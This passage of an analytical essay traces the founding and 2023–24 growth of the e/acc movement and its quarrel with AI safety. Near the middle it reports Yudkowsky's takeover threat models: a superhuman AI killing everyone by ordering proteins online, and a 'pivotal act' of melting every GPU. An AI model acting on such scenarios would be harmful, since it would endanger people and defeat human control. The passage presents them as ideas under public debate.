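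probability of an event ÷ probability of its reverse = e^S

S is the entropy (roughly, the disorder) that the event adds to its surroundings, measured in natural units, and e is about 2.718. An event that adds one unit is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that adds ten units is about 22,000 times as likely. A real billiard shot adds so many units that nobody will ever see one happen in reverse.

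England extended this to compare two states the same matter might end up in. He found that, other things being equal, matter is more likely to reach arrangements that absorb more work from outside and give it off as heat, as a colony of algae does with sunlight.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord took this to be a tendency of the whole universe, which they wrote "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They attributed the claim to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together three separate results. They then extended the idea step by step:

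- Living things that copy themselves use up free energy faster, so evolution is a special case of the tendency.
- Intelligence does the same work on a shorter timescale, by spotting useful patterns that help a creature to gather resources.
- People form larger wholes, such as companies and states, which compete for resources. In a capitalist system the resources tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation.
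- Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence", an idea they credit to Nick Land.
- Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so intelligence will have to leave the planet, and probably biology as well, if it is to keep growing.

They wanted people to help this process along. They described e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and following the "will of the universe".

The economic part of the argument uses a theorem from biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate that depends on how much fitness varies within it. Fitness here means the number of offspring an organism leaves. Suppose that 100 organisms leave 1.1 offspring each and another 100 leave 0.9. The mean is 1.00. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If offspring take after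 their parents, the next generation has 110 of the fitter kind and 90 of the other, and its mean fitness is:

(110 × 1.1 + 90 × 0.9) ÷ 200 = 1.01

The mean has risen by 0.01, which is exactly the variance. If the two groups had started at 1.2 and 0.8, the variance would have been 0.04 and the mean would have risen to 1.04. If all 200 organisms had left one offspring each, nothing would have changed.

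Beff Jezos and bayeslord applied this to companies, technologies and rules. In their view, a government that makes everyone do things the same way removes variety and so slows improvement. They wrote that the market should determine what a new technology is good for.

The theorem supports a weaker claim than this. Fitness means only success at multiplying, and a company that dumps its waste in a river may multiply faster than a cleaner competitor. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on. In the example, the fitter group gradually takes over and the mean levels off at 1.1. The founders can fairly reply that people must therefore keep trying new things. But the arithmetic also assumes that the less fit group can shrink without harming the other. If one variety could kill everybody, which is the kind of failure that people in AI safety fear, adding more varieties would increase the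 danger.

Their case against central control doesn't depend on Fisher. They argued that officials never have complete information and predict the effects of a new rule with models far too simple for a chaotic economy. Even total surveillance would not solve this, because officials would still have to reduce what they learned to terms a human could follow. Information also degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and if the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system fails. Officials therefore tend to suppress variety to make society easier to manage.

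The strongest argument in the *Notes* is that nobody can foresee how a chaotic system will respond to a new regulation. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against economic planning in the 1940s. It works better against detailed management than against a simple prohibition, which does not require anyone to predict the whole economy. It also counts against confidence in acceleration, because if it is right, nobody can foresee the effects of a new form of intelligence either. The founders would answer that people do not need foresight as long as they can adapt after a mistake.

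### Objections to the physics

The fullest criticism of the physics is a LessWrong essay, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. The critic found no mistake in England's derivation but thought the founders had applied it far outside the conditions under which it holds. The derivation covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive useful energy from outside. The Earth is such a system because it receives sunlight, but as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy, so the theory cannot show what the universe as a whole tends toward.

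Even where the theory applies, the condition "other things being equal" matters a lot, because average dissipation is only one of four terms in England's formula. Matter is also more likely to end up in a state that is close to thermal equilibrium, that it could easily leave by the route it came, or that involves about the same dissipation whichever route it takes. The critic asks readers to imagine a tree sealed off with its patch of soil, so that only light and heat can pass. Nearly all the sunlight eventually turns into heat, whether it lands on leaves or bare earth, so the tree barely changes the total. The other terms make rot more likely, and the tree eventually dies.

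The same thing happens with planets. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but so much closer to the Sun that it absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy, yet it has no life. To find out whether life could arise on another planet, a scientist would still have to study that planet's chemistry in detail, and the critic could not think of a case in which England's formula would make that unnecessary.

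The critic's last example is about entropy as a goal. Bacteria produce entropy as they feed and divide, but throwing the same nutrients into a stellar black hole would produce vastly more, however many times the bacteria divided. If the goal is to maximize entropy, the best possible future is one in which everything falls into black holes.

Supporters of e/acc can reply that a technological civilisation releases energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up, for example by splitting uranium. The critic grants this but points out that nobody split uranium until the 1940s, so it cannot explain why life and intelligence arose. Supporters could also object that the black hole example misses the point, because the founders wanted civilisations to convert free energy into "utility" and not merely into heat. That is a fair reading of the *Notes*, but England's formula has no term for utility,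 so the physics gives no reason to expect civilisations to produce it. The best reply may be that e/acc does not need the physics. Someone who has never heard of dissipative adaptation can still believe that markets find good uses for new inventions and that planners don't.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were right and the universe favoured civilisations that consume ever more energy, it would not follow that people should help. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes this point with infant death, which nature also favoured for most of history and which people were right to fight. The critic adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose whether to follow the thermodynamic tendency, it cannot be very strong.

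A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that her death is the will of the universe and describes how the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body will nourish younger living things. Even if all of the doctor's science were correct, it would not be a reason to let her die.

The founders' texts contain two possible answers, one of which is prudential. Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at gathering resources, so anyone who declines to grow will lose ground to those who do. That is a reason to compete, but the winners may not be worth having. The best replicator might be a "paperclipper", AI safety researchers' stock example of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. The founders anticipated something like this and told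 readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because unconscious minds would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. They offered no evidence for this and simply supposed that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a large enough scale.

Swarthy's post contains a better answer because it starts with a value. If the goal is to preserve consciousness, physics only has to help with the means, and the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". But most people in AI safety share that goal. The dispute is then about whether haste or caution is more likely to keep conscious beings alive, a factual question that England's theory doesn't help answer.

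### "You cannot melt the GPUs"

Swarthy's post includes a tweet that bayeslord wrote on 30 May. Bayeslord admitted to being "a bit apprehensive about all of this" and understood why other people were too, but wrote that "the train isn't slowing down." Bayeslord added that nobody could redesign the economy to avoid what was coming, and that "You cannot melt the GPUs." GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train AI, and few people in May 2022 would have known why anyone might want to melt them.

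The idea came from Yudkowsky. On 5 September 2021 he discussed how hard it is to make advanced AI safe in a chatroom of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the log as Ngo and Yudkowsky. He expected a period of three months to two years, at best, in which only a few groups could build AGI. After that, so many groups could build it that one of them would destroy the world. Before then, somebody would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. His example was building tiny self-replicating machines to melt every GPU on Earth.

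He said in the same message that he did not plan to do this. He thought such machines would be needlessly hard to make safe, and he had something else in mind that he did not describe. He used the GPU example to show how powerful, and how far outside acceptable politics, a pivotal act would need to be. The example also let him tell anyone who was outraged, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that."

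The conversation was public about six months before bayeslord's tweet. Shah and Yudkowsky, a later log from the same series, includes a message dated 25 November that refers to public discussion of the exchanges with Ngo. MIRI posted the series on its blog, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Bayeslord may have read it there or picked up the phrase second-hand on Twitter, but the phrase is too odd to be a coincidence. The founders had encountered warnings from the AI safety community before e/acc had a name, and one of them was arguing back.

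Those warnings had grown more pessimistic over the previous months. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* records a conversation between Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous guests in early September 2021. According to MIRI's summary, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he thought survival would take a "miracle", by which he meant a pleasant surprise that proved his picture of the world wrong.

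On 1 April 2022, 60 days before swarthy named e/acc, Yudkowsky went further in a LessWrong post known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling superhuman AI, or even try very hard, and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He proposed measuring dignity in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that doubling a one percent chance to two percent would earn about one point. He advised readers not to panic, lie or attempt desperate schemes, because honest and level-headed people would be best placed to use any unexpected luck. Many readers were unsure how much of the post was a joke because it appeared on April Fools' Day.

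His own allies were unhappy with the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, calls it demotivating and depressing even for someone who accepts that the odds are terrible. ("Outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand.) An engineer who already thought the technology industry had become too timid would presumably have liked it even less. The slogan could plausibly have provoked e/acc, but neither swarthy's ten points nor the *Notes* mention it.

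*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, appeared in June, after the naming and swarthy's post, so it cannot have provoked either. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone without warning, perhaps by ordering proteins over the internet and having an unsuspecting person mix them into the first stage of a microscopic factory. People normally solve hard problems by trial and error, but the first serious failure with a dangerous enough AI would leave nobody to try again, so its builders would have to succeed on the "first critical try". He set a low bar for success, writing "I'll take it" of a powerful AI that did some world-saving task with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people.

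The list also included the pivotal act, this time as "burn all GPUs", and he again said that he did not advocate it. At least one reader told him that repeating the example made AI safety researchers look like supervillains and gave other people a reason to build AGI first.

Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try challenges the founders' theory at its weakest point. Markets and evolution improve things because most failures are survivable, and Yudkowsky claimed that a failure on that try would not be. When Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the *Notes* several weeks later, in July, they answered worries about unconscious machines and about attachment to the human form, but not Yudkowsky's argument. That omission would be strange if they had mainly meant to rebut him. They may not have read his list, or may have thought it too far-fetched to deserve a reply.

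These warnings also offered few, if any, policies for anyone to oppose. Yudkowsky did not ask governments for a worldwide halt until his TIME article of March 2023. In 2021 he predicted that governments would not respond competently to AI. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that humanity could not "just 'decide not to build AGI'", because GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better methods. Bayeslord's tweet expresses much the same fatalism. Both thought AI development would not slow down, but they disagreed about whether it would end in disaster.

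### Which points needed an opponent

The *Notes* are the founders' longest early statement, so they are the best evidence of how much e/acc owed to its quarrel with AI safety. The table sorts their main points by whether each would still have a purpose if nobody had ever warned about AI.

| Point in the *Notes* | Does it need an AI-safety opponent? |
|---|---|
| Life, evolution and intelligence follow from thermodynamics | No |
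| Capitalism is a form of intelligence | No; Land had argued it against Marxists |
| Variety speeds up improvement | No |
| Central control fails | No; it applies to any regulator |
| Intelligence should spread beyond the Earth and beyond biology | No; the stated contrast is with transhumanists |
| Markets should find uses for new technology, without "fear-mongering" | Partly; people fear other technologies too |
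| Freezing civilisation in its present state would be catastrophic | Partly; it also answers degrowth |
| Heavy regulation slows progress, "a contrast to anti-AGI factions of EA" | The argument does not, but the contrast does |
| Nobody need worry about "zombie" superintelligence | Yes |

By a rough count, nine of the 36 points in the *Notes* criticise EA or fear-mongering, or appear under the heading of replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". Three of the nine are really about transhumanism. The nine amount to a few scattered retorts, and without them the *Notes* would still contain a complete argument for free markets, growth and machine intelligence.

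A count like this cannot measure motive. People often write a manifesto because someone has provoked them, then spend most of it on their own beliefs. The founders are also unlikely to have put a joke about EA in their name if EA had been only a minor irritant. But they did not expect every reader to get the joke, since they used one of the three footnotes just to explain that EA stands for effective altruism.

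They also criticized EA for reasons unrelated to AI. Mother Jones quotes an undated post in which Beff Jezos calls giving money to charity "a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He advised people to invest in inspiring start-ups instead. That view is a reason to mock effective altruists even if they never fund any work on AI.

The word "gatekeepers" in his tweet of 1 June is also ambiguous. It could mean effective altruists who wanted AGI kept in careful hands, governments, or companies that kept their best models to themselves, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2. Verdon later told Business Insider that the group created e/acc "to bring balance" between "the forces of constraint" and "the entropic force", but AI safety is only one of the things that could count as a constraint.

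The earlier warnings therefore seem to have contributed to e/acc's founding without supplying most of its content. The founders took from them a named opponent, a few arguments to rebut and part of a joke. They already had a grievance against timid employers and a theory of markets partly borrowed from Land, so they might well have started some pro-technology movement in 2022 even if Yudkowsky had kept quiet. That movement would probably have had a different name and less to say about AGI.

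### A few hundred likes

Very few people noticed e/acc at the time. Swarthy's post shows Beff Jezos's tweet about post-humanism with one retweet and three likes, and Musk's 2018 tweet about the light of consciousness with 37,080 likes. In the first reactions that The New Atlantis collected, several people asked what e/acc was.

Know Your Meme describes the movement's spread over the following months as "moderate virality". Its most popular examples from 2022 have these totals:

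| Date of tweet | Subject | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | A joke design for an e/acc flag | 211 |
| 16 October | A shortage of the stimulant Adderall as "a critical hit against e/acc" | 176 |
| 17 October | A complaint about an e/acc supporter at a party | 214 |

Even these numbers may overstate interest in 2022. The likes accumulated over six to ten months, so some probably date from 2023, when the label was much better known. But likes don't count the people who listened to the founders' live audio conversations, and a small audience of engineers and investors can have more influence than its size suggests. The figures also come from tweets an editor picked, and nobody seems to have counted all the others.

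The tweets suggest what the early audience thought e/acc was. The designer of the flag assigned its four small stars to technology, the market, "alignment" and "poasting" (posting online). Alignment is the AI safety community's word for making AI systems do what people want, so this admirer did not see safety research as the enemy. The most popular of the three tweets came from a user called Daniel, who had met a supporter at a gathering. The supporter failed to persuade him, explaining that the point of e/acc was "letting the robots win and murder us" and then letting them explore the galaxy without us.

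## How the movement grew in 2023

The most popular posts about e/acc in 2022 had about 200 likes each. A post on 30 January 2023 got more than 1,100, and another on 8 March got more than 4,200. The movement was already growing before the pause letter, which most readers saw on or after 29 March. By December, officials in Washington were warning about its influence. The 2023 alarm about AI may have caused some of the growth between March and December, but so may ChatGPT and GPT-4, the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a bad year for start-ups and a fight inside OpenAI.

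### Before the pause letter

Kevin Roose, who wrote the New York Times profile that DT Next reprinted, first heard of e/acc around December 2022. He mainly remembered bored tech workers who met online late at night to discuss politics and philosophy and complain about "the emerging narrative that AI was a looming threat to humanity". That suggests the earlier warnings already bothered them. But Roose was looking back a year later, when the quarrel had become famous.

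In the January post, a user called Chris shared a short video mocking people who think everyone must use less energy "or we'll all die". It had nothing to do with AI, and Know Your Meme records about 417,000 views. The March post, the most widely seen of the period with about 763,000 views, came from the musician Grimes, who has many friends in the technology industry. Her post was closer to friendly criticism than to an endorsement. She suggested "aligned acceleration" and asked how she could persuade e/acc's supporters to pursue every kind of acceleration while also increasing alignment research a thousandfold.

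On 10 March another user joked about a first-year software engineer who believes whatever he has just read on LessWrong, by "Yud probably", and will believe in an AI utopia next week after reading some e/acc tweets. The post got at least about 178,000 views. The joke makes sense only to readers who already see Eliezer Yudkowsky and e/acc as two sides of an argument. Marc Andreessen had called himself an accelerationist on 3 March.

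Grimes also spoke to the founders that month in a live audio conversation quoted in The New Atlantis, telling them that they were "freaking people out" and causing people at non-profits to panic and "agitate for government regulation". If she was right, e/acc was adding to the alarm about AI as well as growing because of it. But the pause letter does not mention e/acc, and its signers had many other reasons to worry.

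These numbers are weak evidence. Twitter counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not that person reads it or agrees with it. The January post's video had only about 130,000 views, less than a third as many as the post itself. Grimes was famous, so almost anything she wrote would have reached a large audience. Twitter did not display view counts until December 2022, so only likes, retweets and similar counts cover both years. The Know Your Meme entry seems to date from about April 2023, because it counts the likes a June 2022 tweet had gathered "in 10 months". It lists no posts from after the letter, so it can't show whether growth changed afterward.

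### From the letter to December

E/acc had no formal membership. People joined simply by adding "e/acc" to their profiles. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds quotes Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who had hoped to find an ally in the movement but found no conferences, meetings or foundations.

*E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, gives the only available follower count, 67,100 for Beff Jezos in early December 2023. A single count can't show how fast an audience grew. Cortés also interviewed Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor at the AI magazine The Gradient, who had noticed the label on more and more profiles "a few months ago". Many of these profiles belonged to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to associate themselves with famous investors. By then the movement had at least seven sub-labels, which one Twitter user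 called "pronouns for tech people".

The press was slow to notice e/acc. On 7 September, 100 days after the statement on extinction, The Irish Times (2023) introduced it as the "latest obscure philosophy" of the technology elite. It reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added the label to their profiles. In January 2024, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) still called the theory obscure, but predicted that readers would hear much more about it.

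| Month | Signs of e/acc's reach | Before or after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Roose first hears of it at about this time | Before |
| January 2023 | Joke about energy use, about 417,000 views | Before |
| February | No dated example | Before |
| March | Andreessen calls himself an accelerationist; posts with about 763,000 and 178,000 views | Before |
| April | Know Your Meme's entry, probably | After |
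| May and June | An engineer, Rohan Pandey, discovers e/acc; Andreessen's first essay | After |
| July and August | No dated example, though the label may have been spreading in profiles | After |
| September | The Irish Times explains the label to its readers | After |
| October | Andreessen's manifesto | After |
| November | Hundreds attend an e/acc party; OpenAI's board crisis | After |
| December | Forbes names Guillaume Verdon; New York Times profile | After |

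The party took place on 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference. Hundreds of people filled a three-storey nightclub in San Francisco, where Grimes played records under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". She told people that she deeply disagreed with the movement but wanted to encourage discussion in "enemy territory". Another sign showed a neural network with the words "Come and Take It".

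It is rarely known, even roughly, when a supporter discovered e/acc. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, came across it in May or June 2023, when the alarm about AI was at its height. But he told Dodds that he liked its ethical system, which matched what he was already trying to achieve in life, and he described building AI as part of the "thermodynamic will of the universe". He did not mention the warnings, though they may still have led him to e/acc if the argument over extinction brought it to his attention.

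### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen was the movement's most influential recruit, and he publicly explained his anger. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June, a week after the statement on extinction. He thought AI would make people more intelligent and so improve nearly everything they do. He called the public debate a moral panic and discussed five fears about AI. He accepted that it would help bad people do bad things, but rejected the fears that it would kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, and worsen inequality.

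Andreessen's first reason for dismissing the risk of extinction was that the idea is a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but in his view AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, because it is not alive. People in AI safety can reply that the danger doesn't depend on life or desire. A chess program isn't alive, but it reliably makes the moves that defeat its opponent, and a much more capable program could do great damage while pursuing some other goal. Andreessen would have needed to show that such a program is impossible, or that its owners could always stop it.

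His second objection was that the fear is unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know they were approaching danger. These are fair questions, and he is right that "You can't prove it won't happen!" is a poor answer, but he did not say what evidence would change his own mind.

He then attacked his opponents' motives, borrowing economists' distinction between the "Baptists" who sincerely wanted Prohibition and the "bootleggers" who profited from it. He thought sincere campaigners for AI rules would likewise end up helping big companies keep out competitors. He described paid AI safety researchers as bootleggers too, and compared the AI safety community to an apocalyptic cult whose wealthy donors had until recently included Bankman-Fried. He complained of people who wanted "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He did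 not name Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky's TIME article had appeared ten weeks earlier.

The 2023 alarm clearly provoked at least part of this essay. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he felt he had to answer a "hysterical" reaction to AI, which he compared to "COVID hysteria". He had already called himself an accelerationist in March, so the alarm did not convert him, but it gave him a reason to write an essay that many more people read.

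But extinction takes up less than a fifth of the essay. Andreessen wrote at similar length about the fear of harmful output, drawing on what he called his "front row seat" to arguments over what social media companies should remove. He claimed that "AI alignment" had become the name for a new attempt to police speech. AI safety researchers use the term for a technical problem, but he tied it to an older grievance from the techlash. He ended with China, and called its possible dominance of AI the greatest risk of all.

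In October, Andreessen (2023) argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that growth is the source of everything good and that only technology can sustain it for ever. He called for a thousandfold increase in energy use and a population of 50 billion or more. He also endorsed "accelerationism", meaning deliberate efforts to speed up technology, and named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints", along with Nick Land and Kevin Kelly.

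The manifesto has a section called "The Enemy". There Andreessen claims that society has suffered a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades" under twelve different names:

- Five of the names come from environmental politics: "sustainability", "ESG" (environmental, social and governance standards for companies), "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth".
- "Social responsibility" and "stakeholder capitalism" concern what companies owe to people other than their shareholders.
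- "Trust and safety" and "tech ethics" are familiar from the techlash.
- The others are "Precautionary Principle", "risk management" and "existential risk".

"Existential risk" comes first on Andreessen's list, but he doesn't discuss it separately. A campaign that began sixty years ago cannot be a response to the pause letter. He does write about AI elsewhere in the manifesto and, among other things, calls preventable deaths from slowing it down "a form of murder". But he doesn't mention effective altruism or AI safety by name. He also says that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, a gentler position than he took in June.

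Fortune (2023) described both essays as largely concerned with "bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents", and the manifesto as above all a defence of endless growth and libertarian capitalism. The second description fits the manifesto better, since most of it would make sense to a reader who had never heard of AI risk. Andreessen seems to have written the June essay in response to the alarm about AI, and the October manifesto to defend a much older set of beliefs.

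Some of his critics suspected a simpler, commercial motive. Disconnect argued that AI gave his firm a new story to tell after the cryptocurrency boom it had promoted collapsed. Citation Needed listed other threats to his business, including workers' organising, public suspicion and lawmakers' interest in new rules. A commercial motive fits both his enthusiasm for AI and his anger at the alarm, because warnings about extinction could lead to rules that cost him money. It doesn't easily explain why he attacked sustainability and praised two pseudonymous philosophers, since neither obviously helped his investments.

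### The fight over OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, on Friday 17 November. By the following Tuesday Altman had his job back, and most of the board were leaving. Within eight hours of the firing, Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, had called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Verdon wrote that nobody would trust doomers again. Lichtenberg (2023) reported that Andreessen responded on Twitter with "e/acc", the equivalent of "I told you so".

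Journalists told a similar story in calmer language. The Free Press presented the dispute as one between effective altruists, who wanted regulators to manage a dangerous technology, and e/acc, whose supporters trusted the market. PYMNTS's *What Does it Mean to be Good for Humanity?* explained the terms to business readers because mainstream journalists were using them more often. Citation Needed says e/acc began to enter the mainstream with the crisis.

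That story may have been mostly wrong. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk played little part. The directors were mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision, and employees had accused him of dishonesty. The anonymous source might have wanted to play down an unpopular motive, but the complaints about Altman's conduct were real.

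Altman was an odd hero for accelerationists. In May he had signed the statement on extinction, and he spent much of 2023 warning politicians about existential danger. He had also once joked in reply to Beff Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me". His new defenders evidently forgave him for raising the alarm because they thought the board wanted to slow his company down.

The publicity that e/acc gained in November came only indirectly from the 2023 alarm about AI. The warnings had accustomed reporters to the idea that AI's builders might fear their own work, which made it easier to see OpenAI's boardroom dispute as a fight over the risk of extinction. But some directors had ties to EA, which Bankman-Fried had already made notorious, so reporters might well have told the same story without the pause letter.

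### Verdon's unmasking and a third position

On 1 December Forbes revealed, against his will, that Beff Jezos was Verdon. The next day he posted a photograph of himself under his real name. He told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that his persona's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". If he was right that Twitter's ranking system promoted extreme posts, his quarrels with doomers may have spread partly for that reason, whatever his readers thought of AI risk.

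Readers also learned that e/acc's leading voice ran an AI hardware start-up, Extropic, which had helped to sponsor the November party. He would profit if the world bought more AI, but he had also taken a considerable personal risk. According to The New Atlantis, he left a job at a large technology company, sold his car, moved in with his parents, took out a loan and bought $100,000 worth of AI chips to start a company from home. Roose thought the unmasking removed some of e/acc's mystique without dampening its followers' enthusiasm. The unmasking came too late to explain much of the movement's growth in 2023.

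A few days earlier Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had offered an alternative. Fortune (2023) describes his 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin called his position "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential development. He agreed that technology had done enormous good but thought superintelligent AI might be an exception. He wanted people to develop technologies that make attacks harder faster, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that society would be safer without a central authority deciding what anyone may build.

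Before publishing his essay, Buterin took comments from both camps. He thanked Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute, Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, and Sriram Krishnan of Andreessen Horowitz. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, suggested that the essay may be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes ever shared with approval. In June, Andreessen had proposed using AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. The two sides could agree about defence because it didn't require anyone to stop developing AI. They still disagreed about what to do if an AI company got ahead of the defences.

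### Asparouhova's explanation

Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis is the most careful attempt to explain e/acc's popularity. She begins with the historian of technology Carlota Perez. In Perez's account, technologists see a breakthrough's potential before anyone else and spend years building on it. Investors then pour in money and create a bubble, which bursts. Society reflects on the technology and learns to live with it only afterwards. The builders are usually the technology's advocates throughout. In the 1990s, for example, programmers fought American export controls on encryption and did not want restrictions on how people used their free software.

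AI's builders broke this pattern by expressing regret in advance. Asparouhova suggests several reasons. The big companies had seen what happened to social media executives and may have wanted to win over regulators. Some technologists are drawn to calculating risks and designing rules. Venture capital funding had also crashed in 2022, and she wonders whether asking for regulation reassured a declining industry that it still mattered. E/acc's supporters found their colleagues' timidity "strange and disheartening". To that extent, she thinks, e/acc is a reaction to the warnings.

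But many supporters did not work on AI, so she looks beyond the quarrel over AI safety to explain why e/acc became popular. In her view, it appealed to people who had been on the defensive since the techlash and wanted to be proud of their work again. The typical "decel" was an employee of a large technology company who had given up on making history and settled for promotions. She calls e/acc a "cultural mirror" of this mood rather than a programme. In one informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right.

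Someone who makes accounting software has no professional stake in whether AI can be controlled. But if the most admired people in the industry say their own inventions might kill everyone, that person may take this as another admission that the critics of technology were right all along. In her explanation, the warnings mattered because people in the industry were already sensitive to such criticism, and another public show of self-doubt might have had a similar effect.

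Her examples of prominent supporters include Chris Prucha of Notion, which makes note-taking software, and Ciaran Lee of Intercom, which makes customer service tools. The January joke about energy also fits, since its target was environmentalism. But the wider software industry was adopting AI in 2023. Notion and Intercom both launched AI products early that year, so rules on AI might have affected them directly. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman during the crisis, as saying that EA and e/acc were "mostly the same people", separated by whether they minded humanity's extinction. If Shear was right, many of e/acc's supporters had come from circles where people talked about AI risk constantly. Nobody surveyed them, so both accounts rest on personal impressions.

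The timing is also a problem for Asparouhova's explanation. The techlash was already about six years old when 2023 began, and something must have turned an old resentment into a popular label that year.

### What the dates allow

Each possible cause should have produced growth at a different time.

| Possible cause | When growth should speed up | Fit with what happened |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 alarm | From 29 March, and again from 30 May | Too late for the growth of January to mid-March; fits Andreessen's June essay |
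| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | From December 2022, and again from 14 March | Fits the early growth; GPT-4 came 15 days before most people saw the letter |
| FTX's collapse | From November 2022 | Fits the early growth, but ChatGPT came out the same month |
| The fall in venture funding | Gradually, from 2022 | May help explain who joined, but predicts no particular jump |
| The board crisis | Suddenly, from 17 November 2023 | Fits the burst of press coverage; too late for anything earlier |

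ChatGPT is the most likely cause of the early growth. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) used Google search data to show that public attention to AI had risen sharply since ChatGPT's release. It was published on 23 February, five weeks before most people saw the letter. ChatGPT also made the danger seem more real to many experts, so it probably helped cause both the alarm and the growth of e/acc.

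FTX's collapse could have had a similar effect by making it more enjoyable to mock EA. Andreessen certainly used Bankman-Fried against the AI safety community. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that he saw e/acc as a response to the "moral judgemental-ness" of effective altruists, and he thought it comforted highly paid researchers who were automating other people's jobs. Hendrycks had organised the statement on extinction, so he had some reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve it. But he may be right that people resented moral criticism more than predictions.

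The timing of events in spring 2023 does little to show whether alarm about AI drew people to e/acc. Statista's *Interest in OpenAI on Google searches from September 2022 to June 2024* shows a surge around April 2023, shortly after GPT-4 and the pause letter, and either could have contributed. Searches peaked in November, during the board crisis, but the data measure interest in OpenAI, not e/acc. The statement of 30 May is a better test, because no model as famous as GPT-4 came out that week. A jump in e/acc profiles in early June would be good evidence that the alarm drew people to the movement. Nobody seems to have counted the profiles, and Andreessen's essay is the only major sign of a response.

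Warnings about AI certainly provoked some reaction. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* blamed the spread of extinction fears into the mainstream on television interviews and letters calling for pauses. But people could object to the warnings without joining e/acc, as the libertarians who attacked Yudkowsky's TIME article in March probably did.

The alarm cannot have started e/acc's growth, which was under way by January. It may have sped up that growth after March, and it led at least one rich and prominent supporter to argue for e/acc publicly. It may also have brought in many new supporters that spring, but the movement was still not well known by September. There are too few figures to tell how big e/acc would have been in December if nobody had signed the letter.

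## From online joke to political opposition in 2024

On 16 July 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, published the most careful version of the claim that people in AI safety had helped to create their own opponents. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to act in ways that greatly increased its power, whatever its motives. Its members raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, gave preference in jobs and grants to people who worried about AI, and tried to stop developers from releasing research and model weights. Ngo thought that any group that gets things done behaves like this to some extent, but that people in AI safety did so unusually often because they felt that time was short and that nobody else would act. Outsiders cannot easily check anyone's motives, so they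 judge a proposal by who would gain power from it.

The last of the five kinds of backlash Ngo listed was an accelerationist movement "focused on open-source AI", a term that in this debate usually means open-weight models. The other four included complaints about secretive labs and billionaire donors. One reader could see how power-seeking might have caused those four, but not how it had caused e/acc.

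Ngo replied in the comments that e/acc had come together partly to defend open source against attacks from AI safety. It had begun, he said, as some "random twitter anons" and had since become an organised political movement. He thought hostility to open source was perhaps the biggest reason for the change, since "It's much easier to form a movement when you have an enemy." He called the result a "massive own goal" that might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to regulating AI.

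This claim is about how e/acc organised, not how it began, so the founding date does not refute it. As evidence, Ngo said he had seen e/acc flags with the slogan "come and take it", referring to AI chips (GPUs), and that proposals for governing AI had directly triggered these flags. He also said he had talked to several principled libertarians who were too mature to join a movement because of memes, but who had moved towards e/acc through a shared dislike of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill.

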